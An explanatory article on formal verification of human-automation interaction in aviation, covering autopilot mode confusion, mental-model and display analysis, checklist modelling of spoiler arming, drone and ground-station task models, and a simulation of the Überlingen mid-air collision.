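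The same thing happened in 1989 to an airline crew, who described it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme for pilots. They were passing 26,500 feet on the way to 27,000 when the controller cleared them to descend to 24,000. The autopilot had already entered Capture mode when the first officer set the new altitude. The aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, too slowly for either pilot to notice, and no altitude warning sounded. They discovered the problem at 28,500 feet, when the controller asked for their altitude. At a steady 300 feet per minute, the climb from 26,500 feet would have taken more than six minutes.

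The mode annunciator would not have shown the pilots whether an altitude limit applied, because it displays Vertical Speed the same way in either case. Pilots can work this out by comparing the dial with the altimeter, but Degani and colleagues write that many do not know they can.

### Two explanations, each wrong once

Pilots usually see the aircraft capture whatever altitude they set, so a pilot might reasonably conclude that Capture mode always flies to the altitude on the dial. Rushby calls this the folk model. According to the manufacturer's training manual, however, turning the dial during a capture returns the autopilot to Vertical Speed mode. What happens next depends, as usual, on whether the new altitude is ahead of or behind the aircraft's current altitude.

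| New altitude | Folk model predicts | Training manual predicts | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,500 ft | Level-off | Level-off | Levels off |
| 26,500 ft | Level-off | Level-off | Levels off |
| 25,500 ft | Level-off | Climb without limit | Levels off |
| 24,500 ft | Level-off | Climb without limit | Climbs without limit |

The manual's error is less serious than the folk model's, because the aircraft still goes to the altitude on the dial. The folk model fails in the situation the 1989 crew encountered.

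Rushby found these failures with Murphi, which he also used in his MD-88 study. This time the model had to include altitudes, because the outcome depends on how they compare. Eleven levels were enough, with the aircraft moving one level per step. The invariant again requires the pilot's belief about the limit to match the autopilot's setting. Murphi searched a few hundred states in a fraction of a second and reported a violation.

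The first counterexample was shorter than the one Rushby prints. He disabled two rules and narrowed the invariant to make Murphi return a trace resembling case 4. When he changed a couple of lines to replace the folk model with the manual's model, Murphi returned a trace resembling case 3.

A better manual cannot solve the problem. Suppose two aircraft are at 26,000 feet in Capture mode, both climbing to 27,000. One started its capture at 25,000 feet and the other, which had been climbing more slowly, at 25,800. Their displays show the same mode, altitude and target. Both pilots now select 25,500 feet. The first aircraft descends and levels off, while the second climbs without limit. Any rule that uses only the displayed information gives both pilots the same prediction, so it is wrong for one of them. A pilot could read the altimeter at the switch to Capture and remember the altitude, but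 Rushby considers this feasible only in theory.

The 1989 crew called the logic a design flaw and proposed that the autopilot should never climb above the last assigned altitude when a pilot selects a lower one. Rushby agreed that it was a flaw but thought their repair would still leave pilots without a simple and accurate mental model. He suggested either a light beside the altitude window that is on whenever a capture will occur, or new logic in which turning the dial during a capture engages Change Level mode. The new logic would let the pilot predict the outcome before turning the dial, while the light would show it only afterward.

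### Running the machine beside the user's model

Degani and colleagues propose a general method for checking a display and a manual against the machine. Like Rushby's, it compares two state machines, and here the user's model comes from the training manual. The analyst sorts the autopilot's events by whether the user can tell them apart. Distinguishable events each have their own counterpart in the user's model, masked events look the same to the user as other events, and the rest are invisible. The autopilot has five distinguishable events and seven masked ones in two groups.

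The analyst then builds a combined machine whose states are pairs: the autopilot's state and the state the user believes it is in. Both halves start at their initial states. When the autopilot makes a move the user can see, the user's half makes the matching move. An invisible event changes only the autopilot's half. The analyst follows every event from each pair reached to find all the combinations that can arise.

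When both halves of the pair are in Capture mode, turning the altitude dial is a single event for the user, but it sometimes leads to Vertical Speed mode with a limit and sometimes without one. The combined machine therefore has two arrows with the same label and different destinations. Degani and colleagues found a second ambiguity in Hold Altitude mode, where turning the thumbwheel after changing the target can start either a limited or an unlimited climb.

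The user's task determines whether an ambiguity matters. With the autopilot, the pilot must always be able to tell whether the aircraft will capture the selected altitude. Degani and colleagues illustrate this with a small machine that starts in state 1 and has one button. The button takes it to state 2 if a condition is true and to state 3 if it is false, and from either state the machine goes on to state 5. A user who only needs to reach state 5 can press the button without knowing the condition, but one who has to pass through state 3 must see whether the condition is true before pressing.

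The combined machine can reveal three kinds of mismatch:

- **The user expects the wrong result.** This is called an error state. A pilot with the folk model who selects 24,500 feet in case 4 expects a descent and gets a climb.
- **The user believes that an available action is impossible.** This is a blocking state. Suppose a pilot thinks that only the buttons can end Hold Altitude mode. After the pilot has set a new target, an accidental nudge of the thumbwheel starts a climb or descent that has no place in the pilot's model.
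- **The user believes that an impossible action is available.** This is an augmenting state. Combéfis (2013), in *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, a doctoral thesis that builds on this work, describes a video recorder stopped just before the end of its tape. If the user presses play, the recorder may start playing, or it may reach the end at once and start rewinding by itself. The pause command works in only one of these two states, so a user who assumes that the tape is playing may press a button that does nothing.

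The same reasoning can determine the least a display must show. In another example from Degani and colleagues, a machine has four states and three buttons, alpha, beta and gamma, and the user must never enter state 4. Gamma is always safe. Beta is safe in state 1 but leads from state 2 to state 4, so a display that reads only "safe" or "danger" would not tell the user when to avoid beta. Showing all four states would work but is unnecessary, because the same buttons are safe in states 2 and 3, so those states can share one indication. The user needs to know only whether the machine is in state 1, where beta is safe and alpha is not, or in state 2 or 3, where alpha is safe and beta is not.

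### Full control and the smallest mental model

Combéfis turned these ideas into a property called full control. It separates commands, which the user gives, from observations, which are events that the machine produces and the user can see. A mental model allows full control if, after every sequence of events that the machine and the model can both follow,

commands in the mental model = commands that the machine accepts, and

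observations in the mental model ⊇ observations that the machine can produce.

The user must therefore know exactly which commands will work and must never see an event that their mental model rules out. The model may, however, allow for events that never happen. This makes smaller models possible, because the user can sometimes treat two machine states as one if they differ only in what they might display.

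Not every machine has such a model. If the same visible sequence can end in either of two states that accept different commands, the user cannot know which commands are available. The video recorder's model has 1,088 states, and a single unannounced change from playing to rewinding is enough to prevent full control for this reason. Combéfis suggests adding an observation for that change.

When a full-control model exists, an algorithm can generate the smallest one. One of the thesis's three algorithms sorts event sequences into three classes:

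1. Sequences that the machine can perform must appear in the mental model.
2. Sequences that end in a command the machine would refuse must not appear.
3. Sequences that end in an observation the machine would not produce at that point may appear or not.

The algorithm then looks for the smallest state machine that fits the first two classes, using the freedom in the third class to merge states. Another algorithm starts with the machine and merges states that the user doesn't need to distinguish. The last algorithm learns the model by making queries about sequences of events and revising its guess whenever it finds a counterexample.

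The thesis applies the idea to two switches on a Boeing 777 autopilot panel, which turn the captain's and the first officer's flight directors on and off. Both switches work in all four combinations of on and off, so the smallest full-control model has one state. Under this property, the pilots do not need to see whether either flight director is on, but a pilot who follows the steering cues does need to know. Full control guarantees that the user knows which commands will work, but not necessarily what the machine is doing.

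The capture problem could go undetected for the same reason. Pilots can use the same buttons and dials in Vertical Speed mode with or without a limit, so full control alone does not require the mental model to distinguish the two cases. To catch the problem, an analyst has to label them as different modes and require the mental model to distinguish them. Combéfis provides a mode-preserving variant of the generation problem for this purpose.

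The other obstacle was the size of the 777 model, which came from ADEPT, a NASA tool in which designers describe an interface as tables of logic. The model had 38 tables, and even after Combéfis cut it to 11 it was too large to analyse whole, so he worked on fragments with fewer tables and smaller ranges of values. This produced a minimal full-control model for one fragment and revealed a potential mode confusion in another. But if a variable that ran from −180 to 180 is limited to 0 to 25, the analysis misses anything that a negative value would trigger. Finding no problems in a fragment is therefore weak evidence that the whole autopilot has none. *Automatic Detection of Potential Automation Surprises for ADEPT Models* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2016) later described how to run the analysis within the design tool, where a designer can still change the logic easily.

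### Manuals, training and recovery

Combéfis proposes using the generated models to write user and training manuals. A manual must cover at least the smallest model, because a user who knows less will sometimes be wrong about which commands work. If no full-control model exists, no manual or course can solve the problem, and the designer has to change the display or the logic. An analyst can also write an existing manual as a state machine and check it against a state machine of the real system, as Degani and colleagues did.

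The smallest model may not be the easiest to learn, because it can combine modes that pilots think of separately. A slightly larger model with familiar names might be easier to remember. Printing the right model in a manual also does not guarantee that pilots will know it, since many of the pilots surveyed by Mauro and colleagues could not explain altitude capture.

Because the display hides the altitude at which a capture started, a recovery procedure has to work from every state that looks the same on the display. Rushby's rules suggest that turning the dial during a capture and then pressing Change Level would work. In his model, pressing Change Level always sets a limit and points the aircraft towards the altitude on the dial, so the pilot reaches the new altitude in all four cases without knowing where the capture started.

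This procedure follows from the model and would need to be tested in a simulator. Change Level flies with the throttle at its limit, which pilots may not want for a small correction. They would also have to press the button after every such turn of the dial, because if they wait for a sign of trouble, they may wait as long as the 1989 crew did.

### An adviser that learns its pilot's preferences

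A manual can describe an autopilot with fixed logic, but some newer systems change their behaviour in use. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, January 2025) presents an adviser for pilots of small urban aircraft. It compares positions from GPS, from lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and from an inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's motion. If the sensor in use appears unreliable, the adviser alerts the pilot, who can agree or disagree.

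The adviser sorts position errors into four ranges. It never alerts in the normal range and always alerts in the safety range. In the two ranges between them, level 1 and level 2, it learns from the pilot's responses whether to alert, separately for each sensor. With three sensors and two adjustable levels, the adviser can end up with any of 2⁶ = 64 alert patterns, so the manual cannot specify which one the pilot will see.

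Because the adviser learns, the absence of an alert is also ambiguous. The sensor may be working well, or the adviser may have learned that this pilot does not want to hear about errors of that size. The interface therefore shows what the adviser has learned on a severity bar beside the map, with red for the levels that will trigger an alert and green for those that will not. The bar makes the hidden state visible, as Rushby's light would do for the capture.

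To verify the design, Ganeriwala and colleagues described the pilot and the adviser as components in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard notation for embedded systems. In a tool named AGREE, they gave each component a contract, which states assumptions about the component's inputs and guarantees about its behavior when those assumptions hold. AGREE then tries to prove that the requirements on the whole system follow from the contracts. It does not examine the components' internal workings, which keeps the proof small enough to be practical.

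The adviser's contract requires it to rate a sensor as reliable in the normal range and unreliable in the safety range. The pilot's contract requires the pilot to answer each alert within a set time. The requirements on their interaction depend on the pilot's answers because the adviser acts on them and learns from them.

Ganeriwala and colleagues then used AMASE, an extension of AGREE for analysing faults, to break the pilot's contract. In the injected fault, the pilot gives no response while an alert is active. Two requirements failed. One simply stated that the pilot responds, so its failure was inevitable. The other was a safety requirement, which allows an unreliable sensor to remain in use only if

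- the pilot disagreed with the alert,
- the sensor became unreliable in the current step, or
- no reliable sensor was available in the previous step.

The counterexample had two steps. In the first, the active sensor had a level 1 error, the adviser rated it unreliable, a reliable alternative was available, and the pilot did not answer. In the second, the same sensor was still in use, its error had grown to level 2, and the pilot still had not answered. None of the three exceptions applied.

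As a fallback, the adviser described in the paper switches sensors by itself if the pilot does not respond within five seconds and the error is within a safety threshold. The counterexample contains no such switch, and the paper does not explain whether the contracts omit the fallback or the two steps cover less than five seconds. In later runs in the X-Plane flight simulator, the agent did switch sensors without pilot input. A proof with the fallback in the contracts would cover every case the model allows, including those the simulator runs did not test.

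The proof also leaves out the learning. An alert should become more likely after the pilot accepts it and less likely after the pilot rejects it, but the AADL model does not represent these likelihoods. The learning runs in a separate program built on Soar, a framework for rule-based agents. The program receives a reward of +1 when its decision matches the pilot's preference and −1 otherwise. AGREE can show that the system is safe if the adviser meets its contract, but the evidence that the learning program behaves as intended comes from trials.

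Those trials used a scripted pilot, and the paper describes its preferences inconsistently. In a table, the pilot wants a GPS warning at level 1 but not at level 2, while according to the text it wants warnings from level 2 upwards. This makes it hard to judge how well the adviser learned. No human pilots took part, so the study provides no evidence that pilots would read the severity bar correctly, or look at it when the adviser is silent.

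## The Before Landing checklist and the spoilers

Rushby and Degani modelled what a pilot believes about an autopilot. Bolton and Bass (2012), in *Using Model Checking to Explore Checklist-Guided Pilot Behavior*, modelled what pilots do at each item of the Before Landing checklist, and used a model checker to combine those steps with everything the aircraft may be doing at the time.

### Spoilers and gear doors

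Spoilers are plates on the wings that reduce lift and slow the aircraft when they deploy. The pilot can arm them with a lever during the approach, so that they deploy automatically on landing, or deploy them by hand after touchdown. If they don't deploy on landing, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway, as American Airlines Flight 1420 did at Little Rock, Arkansas, on 1 June 1999. If they deploy in the air, the wings lose lift and the aircraft may hit the ground hard. A pilot who forgot to arm them may deploy them by hand too soon. Bolton and Bass cite Air Canada Flight 621, in 1970, as an example.

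The spoilers can deploy early if the pilot arms them before the landing gear is down and its doors are fully open. The doors take about ten seconds to open, so the pilot may have to wait, and a pilot who moves on to the next item in the meantime may forget to arm the spoilers. Bolton and Bass took both problems from an earlier account by Degani.

The checklist has five items:

1. Ignition: override, so that the engine can restart if it quits.
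2. Landing gear: down, with three green lights.
3. Spoilers: armed.
4. Flaps: extended to 40 degrees.
5. Annunciator panel: checked, to confirm that the rudder can move freely.

Pilots generally work down the list but sometimes complete items out of sequence. The list also leaves out much of what they need to know. It doesn't include the fact that the flaps stop at 25 degrees on the way to 40, or that the pilot should lower the gear only once the glide slope indicator starts to move. This indicator shows how far the aircraft is from the descent path to the runway.

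### A task as a tree with rules

Bolton and Bass wrote this knowledge down in the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM), a language for task models. *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) defines the language and applies it to the example of the driver whose cruise control carries the car through a red light.

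An EOFM model is a tree that runs from an activity with a goal, such as preparing for landing, down to single actions, such as pulling the gear lever. An activity can have a precondition that must be true before it starts, a completion condition that is true once it has achieved its goal, and a repeat condition that must be true for it to repeat.

Each breakdown also has one of nine operators, which sets how many of the parts the person must do and in what order. For example, *ord* requires every part in the listed order, *and_par* requires every part in any order and lets them overlap, *xor* requires exactly one part, and *sync* requires every part at the same moment.

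At any time, each activity is Ready, Executing or Done. It moves between these states by fixed rules:

| Move | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Ready to Executing | The operator above allows a start, the precondition is true, and the completion condition is false |
| Ready to Done | The operator above allows a start, but the completion condition is already true, so the person skips the activity |
| Executing to Done | The parts have finished as their operator requires, and the completion condition is true |
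| Executing to Executing | The parts have finished, the completion condition is false, and the repeat condition is true, so the parts return to Ready |
| Done to Ready | The activity above starts again, or the whole task does |

When a pilot works in strict order, the activity of arming the spoilers stays Ready until the pilot has set the flaps to 25 degrees, because *ord* blocks it. Its precondition requires that the pilot wants automatic spoilers and that both the spoiler light and the gear door light are off. Once all of this is true, the activity is Executing and the pilot pulls the lever. The spoiler light comes on, which satisfies the completion condition, and the activity is Done. If the pilot prefers to deploy the spoilers by hand, the completion condition is true from the beginning, so the activity goes straight from Ready to Done.

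Because the rules are exact, a program can translate the tree into the input language of the model checker SAL. The Before Landing task took 86 lines in EOFM and 155 after translation. Bolton and Bass made two versions, one with *ord* at the top and one with *and_par*. They left out the annunciator panel because the model has no rudder.

### Eighteen seconds of approach

The task model is one of five parts. The mission model records whether the pilot wants to arm the spoilers, and the model checker checks both cases. The interface model contains the levers, lights and indicators, and the automation model contains the gear, doors, flaps and spoilers. The environment model contains only the aircraft's position on the approach. The pilot's actions change the automation, which changes the lights and indicators, and the pilot's next action depends on them. The pilot and the rest of the system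 take turns, so each has time to respond to the other.

The position also serves as the clock, running from 0 to 18 in one-second steps. The glide slope indicator comes alive at position 1 and shows at position 17 that the aircraft has reached the glide slope. The pilot can lower the gear from position 1 and set the flaps to 25 degrees from position 11 and to 40 degrees from position 17. The gear doors take ten steps to open from when the pilot pulls the gear lever.

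Bolton and Bass checked two safety properties:

- **Arming property.** At position 18, the spoilers are armed if the pilot wants them armed, and unarmed otherwise.
- **Door property.** The spoilers are never armed while the gear doors are opening.

The modelled spoilers can be armed or unarmed but cannot deploy, so the door property forbids a condition that can cause early deployment rather than the deployment itself.

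### Spoilers first, gear second

The model checker proved both properties for the pilot who works in strict order, in just over a second each, after visiting 239 states. The arming property also held for the pilot who works in any order, after 725 states, but the door property failed. In the counterexample, the pilot arms the spoilers before doing anything else and then lowers the gear, so the doors begin to open with the spoilers already armed.

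This pilot satisfies every precondition in the task model. In the model, the gear door light must be off before the pilot arms the spoilers. That light is on only while the doors are moving, so it is off both when they are fully open, as the pilot needs them to be, and when they are still closed. Like the autopilot display that hides the altitude at which a capture started, the light looks the same in two states that call for different actions. Here, though, three green lights resolve the ambiguity by showing whether the gear is down.

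Bolton and Bass therefore added a condition that the green lights must be on before the pilot arms the spoilers. The gear is fully down before the doors finish opening, so if the green lights are on and the door light is off, the doors must be open. Both properties then held for both pilots. The strict-order model still had 239 states, because a pilot who works in order always lowers the gear before arming the spoilers. The any-order model shrank from 725 states to 431.

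### Doors that open too slowly

Aging hydraulics can slow the doors down. To study this, Bolton and Bass kept the new condition and let the doors take any whole number of seconds from 10 to 17. The door property still held for both pilots, with 1,403 states in strict order and 1,931 in any order. The arming property failed for both:

| Position | Strict order, doors take 17 seconds | Any order, doors take 16 seconds |
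|---|---|---|
| Start | Pilot sets the ignition | Pilot sets the ignition |
| 1 | Pilot lowers the gear | Pilot lowers the gear |
| 11 | Pilot sets the flaps to 25 degrees | Pilot sets the flaps to 25 degrees |
| 17 | Door light is still on, so the pilot waits | Door light goes off, and the pilot sets the flaps to 40 degrees |
| 18 | Door light goes off, spoilers unarmed | Spoilers unarmed |

Neither pilot breaks a rule. In the any-order run, the pilot can arm the spoilers at only one moment, but the flaps are due then too, and the pilot sets those instead. A rule to arm the spoilers first could have prevented the failure in that run. In the strict-order run, the light goes off too late for any such rule to help.

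The proofs for healthy doors also depend on the pilot acting promptly. If a strict-order pilot lowered the gear at position 8 instead of position 1, doors that take ten seconds to open would finish at position 18, and the spoilers would again be unarmed. The model checker proved that this never happens, so the modelled pilot must be unable to wait that long. A radio call could easily delay a real pilot by seven seconds.

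The model also stops early. The arming property treats position 18 as the landing, but the paper describes the aircraft there as having only just begun to descend along the glide slope. An airliner that joins the slope 1,500 feet above the runway and descends at 700 feet per minute has about two more minutes in which to arm the spoilers. On a real approach, slow doors would therefore probably cause trouble because the pilot forgets to arm the spoilers, as Degani described, and not because time runs out, but the modelled pilot never forgets an item. The model also omits the rest of the descent, when the pilot could arm the spoilers late, and the landing, when the pilot could deploy them by hand.

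### Comparing the repairs

Bolton and Bass discussed several repairs and ran the model checker on some of them. Where the table gives two state counts, the first is for the strict-order pilot.

| Repair | Arming too early | Unarmed spoilers with slow doors | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign the spoilers so that arming is safe while the doors open | Hazard removed by design, not checked | Less likely because the pilot can arm earlier, not checked | Expensive retrofit |
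| Block the arming lever until the doors are open | Prevented by design, not checked | No help | Expensive, and may restrict pilots in an emergency |
| Require pilots to deploy the spoilers by hand | Proved safe (118 and 204 states) | Proved safe (676 and 1,002 states) | More pilots may deploy them too early |
| Train pilots to work in strict order | Proved safe (239 states) | Fails | Relies on pilots keeping to the order |
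| Train pilots to arm only with three green lights | Proved safe (239 and 431 states) | Fails | Relies on pilots checking the lights |
| Add a maintenance limit of under 15 seconds to the green-light rule | Proved safe by the green-light rule | Proved safe (1,021 and 1,439 states) | Relies on maintenance |

The proof for deployment by hand means very little. If no pilot wants to arm the spoilers, no modelled pilot pulls the lever, and both properties hold automatically. The model also has no way to deploy spoilers by hand, so a repair can pass every check and still make landings more dangerous by leading pilots to deploy the spoilers too early more often, a danger that Bolton and Bass themselves raise.

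The maintenance limit is more informative, although Bolton and Bass offer it as an example, not an exact threshold. They found failures at 16 and 17 seconds but do not report a separate result for 15. The limit also depends on the approach lasting 18 seconds. They did not vary the environment, and on a faster approach a door that takes 14 seconds might be too slow. Among the repairs in the table, only the redesign deals with both hazards without a new rule for pilots or mechanics.

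### A clock without probabilities

The clock in this model always advances by one second, and the only uncertain duration is the door time, which can take any of eight values. The model checker treats all eight alike, so it can show that at least one leads to failure, or that none below a certain limit does. This suits a maintenance requirement, which has to be sufficient for every aircraft that meets it.

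The analysis cannot show how many landings the problem affects. It would return the same kind of counterexample whether the doors took 16 seconds on half of all approaches or on one in a million. It also cannot rank the repairs by risk, because that depends on how often the doors are slow and how often pilots manually deploy the spoilers too early.

Attaching probabilities carelessly could make the model worse. From position 1, healthy doors take 10 seconds to open and the aircraft takes 17 to reach position 18, so with fixed times the doors always open first. If an analyst replaced both times with memoryless transitions that have the same averages, the aircraft would reach position 18 first with probability (1/17) / (1/10 + 1/17) = 10/27, and 37 percent of approaches with healthy doors would fail. Hydraulic doors in good condition take much the same time at every opening, so fixed times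 are far more realistic. To estimate the risk, an analyst could keep the eight door times and give each one a probability from maintenance records.

### Replaying a model's flights in a simulator

Bolton and Bass write that they kept their model simple and used it to find known problems, and that the method would be most useful for finding unknown ones. Like the Murphi models of the MD-88 incident, their model shows that the method can reproduce a known hazard. They also note that their model has only one pilot, although two pilots fly an airline approach.

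A later extension of the language addresses the missing crew member by modeling tasks that several people share. It adds an operator for passing information between them, which Bolton and Bass (2017) describe in *Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM)*. In their example, a controller gives two pilots a new heading. The pilot flying dials it in, and the pilot monitoring points at the display and reads the heading back to the controller. If the heading read back differs from the one in the display, the pilot flying enters it again. If it differs from the one the controller intended, the exchange starts over.

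A more basic concern is whether such a model behaves like the real system. In 2014, van Paassen, Bolton and Jiménez tested this in *Checking formal verification models for human-automation interaction*, using Paparazzi, an open-source ground station for drones. The modelled operator launches a drone, sends it around the perimeter of a site and over the area inside, watches the battery, and brings the drone back. The model uses battery voltage to track time. The voltage falls from 12.5 when the battery is full to 8.9 when it is dead, in steps of 0.1 volts that each represent about 18 seconds of flight. The operator starts a flight only at 12 volts or more and brings the drone back when the voltage drops below 10.2.

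The model checker proved that the drone always lands at its landing site if the operator checks the battery about every 90 seconds. With a longer interval, or a longer approach and landing, it found a flight that ends elsewhere. The proof depends on an imaginary button that van Paassen and colleagues added to the model, which the operator presses at each check. Without the button, the modelled operator could fly a whole mission without looking at the battery, because EOFM lets two activities run in parallel without forcing the person to alternate between them. If the operator is late, the modelled drone stops progressing until the check takes place. A real drone keeps flying and using up its battery, so the proof does not cover an operator who is late.

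To compare the model with the ground station, they had the model checker generate complete flights and wrote a program that replayed each one. The program clicked the buttons in Paparazzi, which was controlling a simulated drone, and waited for each predicted change before the next click. Every flight played through to the end. The final battery voltages were as follows:

| Flight | Model | Simulation |
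|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| Area survey before the perimeter | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Wind from the north-east | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Wind from the south-west | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Strong wind from the south-west | 10.2 | 10.0 |

van Paassen and colleagues call the differences relatively small, and they are small as a share of the full charge. However, the simulated battery was lower than the model predicted in four of the five flights, which is the dangerous direction. The largest gap, 0.4 volts, represents more than a minute of flight and nearly a third of the 1.3 volts between the point where the operator heads back and a dead battery. A procedure based on this model would need a margin for the error.

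The replay is a fairly easy test to pass. Van Paassen and colleagues took the durations in the model from a flight in the same simulator, and because the program waits for the simulator to catch up, a timing error cannot make a replay fail. A replay also follows only sequences that the model already contains, so it would not reveal Paparazzi behavior that the model lacks. No human operator took part, so the test supports the model of the drone and its interface but provides no evidence that operators behave like the task tree. Van Paassen and colleagues say that generating enough varied flights remains difficult.

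### The search for unknown faults

The drone study was part of a project for the European Space Agency. *Verification Models for Advanced Human-Automation Interaction in Safety Critical Flight Operations* (2014), a slide presentation by IXION, a Spanish company that took part, lists "No new HAI [human-automation interaction] errors discovered" among its conclusions on the drone.

The same project applied EOFM to the control system of a satellite ground station at Kiruna, Sweden. A program derived most of the 580 properties from the task model, so the analyst does not have to guess what might go wrong. One such property is that the operator can start and finish each activity. The model checker ran for four days and found no errors in normal operation. When the team reduced the time available to handle a failed antenna, the modelled operator could no longer complete the task. Some of its steps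 had no deadline, so the team proposed a new order that would let the operator achieve as much as possible. When the team allowed one lapse of attention, the modelled operator could carry out two tasks wrongly, so they recommended additional confirmation dialogs.

These results come closest to new findings about a working procedure, but they are improvements for a scenario that the team had made artificially difficult, and IXION reports no trial of them with operators. The analysis was also laborious. Validating and refining the system model took 60 percent of the effort, and EOFM has no built-in notion of time, so an analyst has to construct any clock by hand, such as the positions on the approach or the drone's battery steps.

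Bolton, Molinaro and Houser's *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior* used a public report to model how an Apache attack helicopter pilot finds targets, obtains clearance by radio and fires. Without errors, the modelled pilot could never fire at a target on the friendly side of the border. When software inserted errors into the task, the model checker found 39, in ten groups, that could lead to friendly fire. In one group, which matches real incidents, the pilot remembers the wrong location and obtains clearance for it.

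Bolton and colleagues describe the other nine groups as plausible and previously unknown. Several are unsurprising, such as the pilot firing by mistake or acting on an old clearance. Others are less obvious, such as the pilot failing to record a new target's position and then obtaining clearance for the location the helicopter was heading to before. They had no Apache to test these errors on, so it is still unknown whether the real flight computer and radio procedure would prevent them.

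## Two crews and a controller: the Überlingen collision

The checklist model had a single pilot who exchanged no messages with anyone. Much of an airline procedure consists of messages, some of them from machines. On the night of 1 July 2002, a controller and an automatic warning system gave the crew of a Tupolev Tu-154M opposite orders at almost the same moment. The Tupolev, which was taking 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona, collided near Überlingen in southern Germany with a Boeing 757 carrying cargo and two pilots from Bergamo to Brussels. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

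### The last fifty seconds

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which uses transponder signals to track other aircraft without help from the ground. *Aviation Safety*, a NASA study of the collision by Rungta, Brat and colleagues, describes the system's two stages. About 48 seconds before a predicted collision, TCAS issues a traffic advisory so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which instructs them to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units issue opposite instructions.

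The Tupolev and the Boeing were both cruising at 36,000 feet under the control of Zurich. The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders and radio tapes in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
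| 36 | The Tupolev's pilot flying pushes the nose down. TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and descends |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says that TCAS calls for a climb. The instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 30 | The Tupolev's pilot flying pulls the control column, and the descent stops steepening |
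| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the instructor acknowledges it |
| 27 | The Tupolev's pilot flying pushes the column again |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Five people sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. The instructor, in the right-hand seat, supervised the pilot flying. The BFU regarded the instructor as the pilot in command, although the airline's documents named the pilot flying. The copilot, who pointed out both orders to climb, sat behind them and had no official function on that flight.

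The crew had obeyed the controller's first call without reading it back, which gave the controller good reason to repeat it. The repeat came one second after the pilot flying had eased the descent. Learmount, a journalist at FlightGlobal, suggests that it may have confirmed the crew's decision to keep descending. The controller also told them that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock position. Flight International reported that it was at about ten o'clock, and the copilot corrected this aloud in the cockpit ("Here on the left side!").

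The Boeing's crew could hear every exchange between Zurich and the Tupolev because all three were on one frequency. But the Boeing's copilot had left his seat for the lavatory about a minute before the collision and put his headset back on 22 seconds before impact. The Tupolev's crew had nothing to overhear until the Boeing made its report 13 seconds before impact.

### One controller at two desks

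The last recommended moment for the controller to act was 21:33:49 UTC, when the aircraft were 20 nautical miles apart, according to *Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations* (Clancey, Linde and colleagues, 2013). He called the Tupolev one minute later, at 21:34:49.

The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, which the air navigation company had tolerated for years on quiet nights. Maintenance had left him with a reduced radar system and had disabled the visual part of an alarm that warns controllers of conflicts. He was also handling a late Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen on a different frequency, which meant moving between two desks. He had to telephone Friedrichshafen to hand the Airbus over, but seven attempts failed because the main telephone system was off for the maintenance and the backup had a fault.

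The main system was technically available again 55 seconds before the collision, but nobody told him. In the last 48 seconds, the neighbouring centre at Karlsruhe called three times and Friedrichshafen once, but he did not answer.

The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the resolution advisory as the immediate causes. Rungta and colleagues write that the regulations required pilots to follow TCAS in such a conflict. The BFU was less sure that crews could have known this, since it found the international, national and company rules incomplete and partly contradictory. Rungta and colleagues also argue that TCAS was certified as a system that flies the aircraft, when it only advises the pilot. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, similarly criticizes later validation studies, which simulate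 large sets of encounters but vary the pilots' performance very little. The newest collision-avoidance logic includes a model of the pilot's response.

### Simulating the night shift in Brahms

At NASA's Ames Research Center, Clancey and colleagues modeled the situation in Brahms, a language for simulating how people work with each other and with their tools. Unlike a task model, which describes what a person's steps accomplish, such as determining an altitude, a Brahms model describes the person's activities, including walking, looking, waiting and talking, all of which take time and happen in a particular place.

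Brahms represents facts about the world separately from each agent's beliefs, which can be false. Rules called workframes start an activity when the agent's beliefs meet a condition, and their priorities determine which activities interrupt others. Rules called thoughtframes derive new beliefs from old ones. The Überlingen model includes the pilots, two Zurich controllers, the radar, the telephones, TCAS, the aircraft and the layout of the control room. When the simulated controller cannot reach Friedrichshafen, he asks an assistant for another number, which takes about three minutes. If that number fails too, they discuss other options for about 30 seconds, and as a last resort he asks the Airbus's pilots to call the tower.

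The analyst can set each component to work normally or to fail, and so ask "what if" questions about a second controller or a working telephone. Most components, including the telephones, have only these two settings, so the model cannot reproduce a telephone system that came back 55 seconds before the collision without the controller's knowledge.

The model uses activity timings from the accident where possible. In early versions, telephone attempts and routine radio calls lasted 2 to 4 seconds, but in the transcript they averaged 20 to 30. Brahms picks a random duration for each such activity between a minimum and a maximum. It can also update beliefs with a set probability, but in this model every update was certain, so the differences between runs come from how long activities take.

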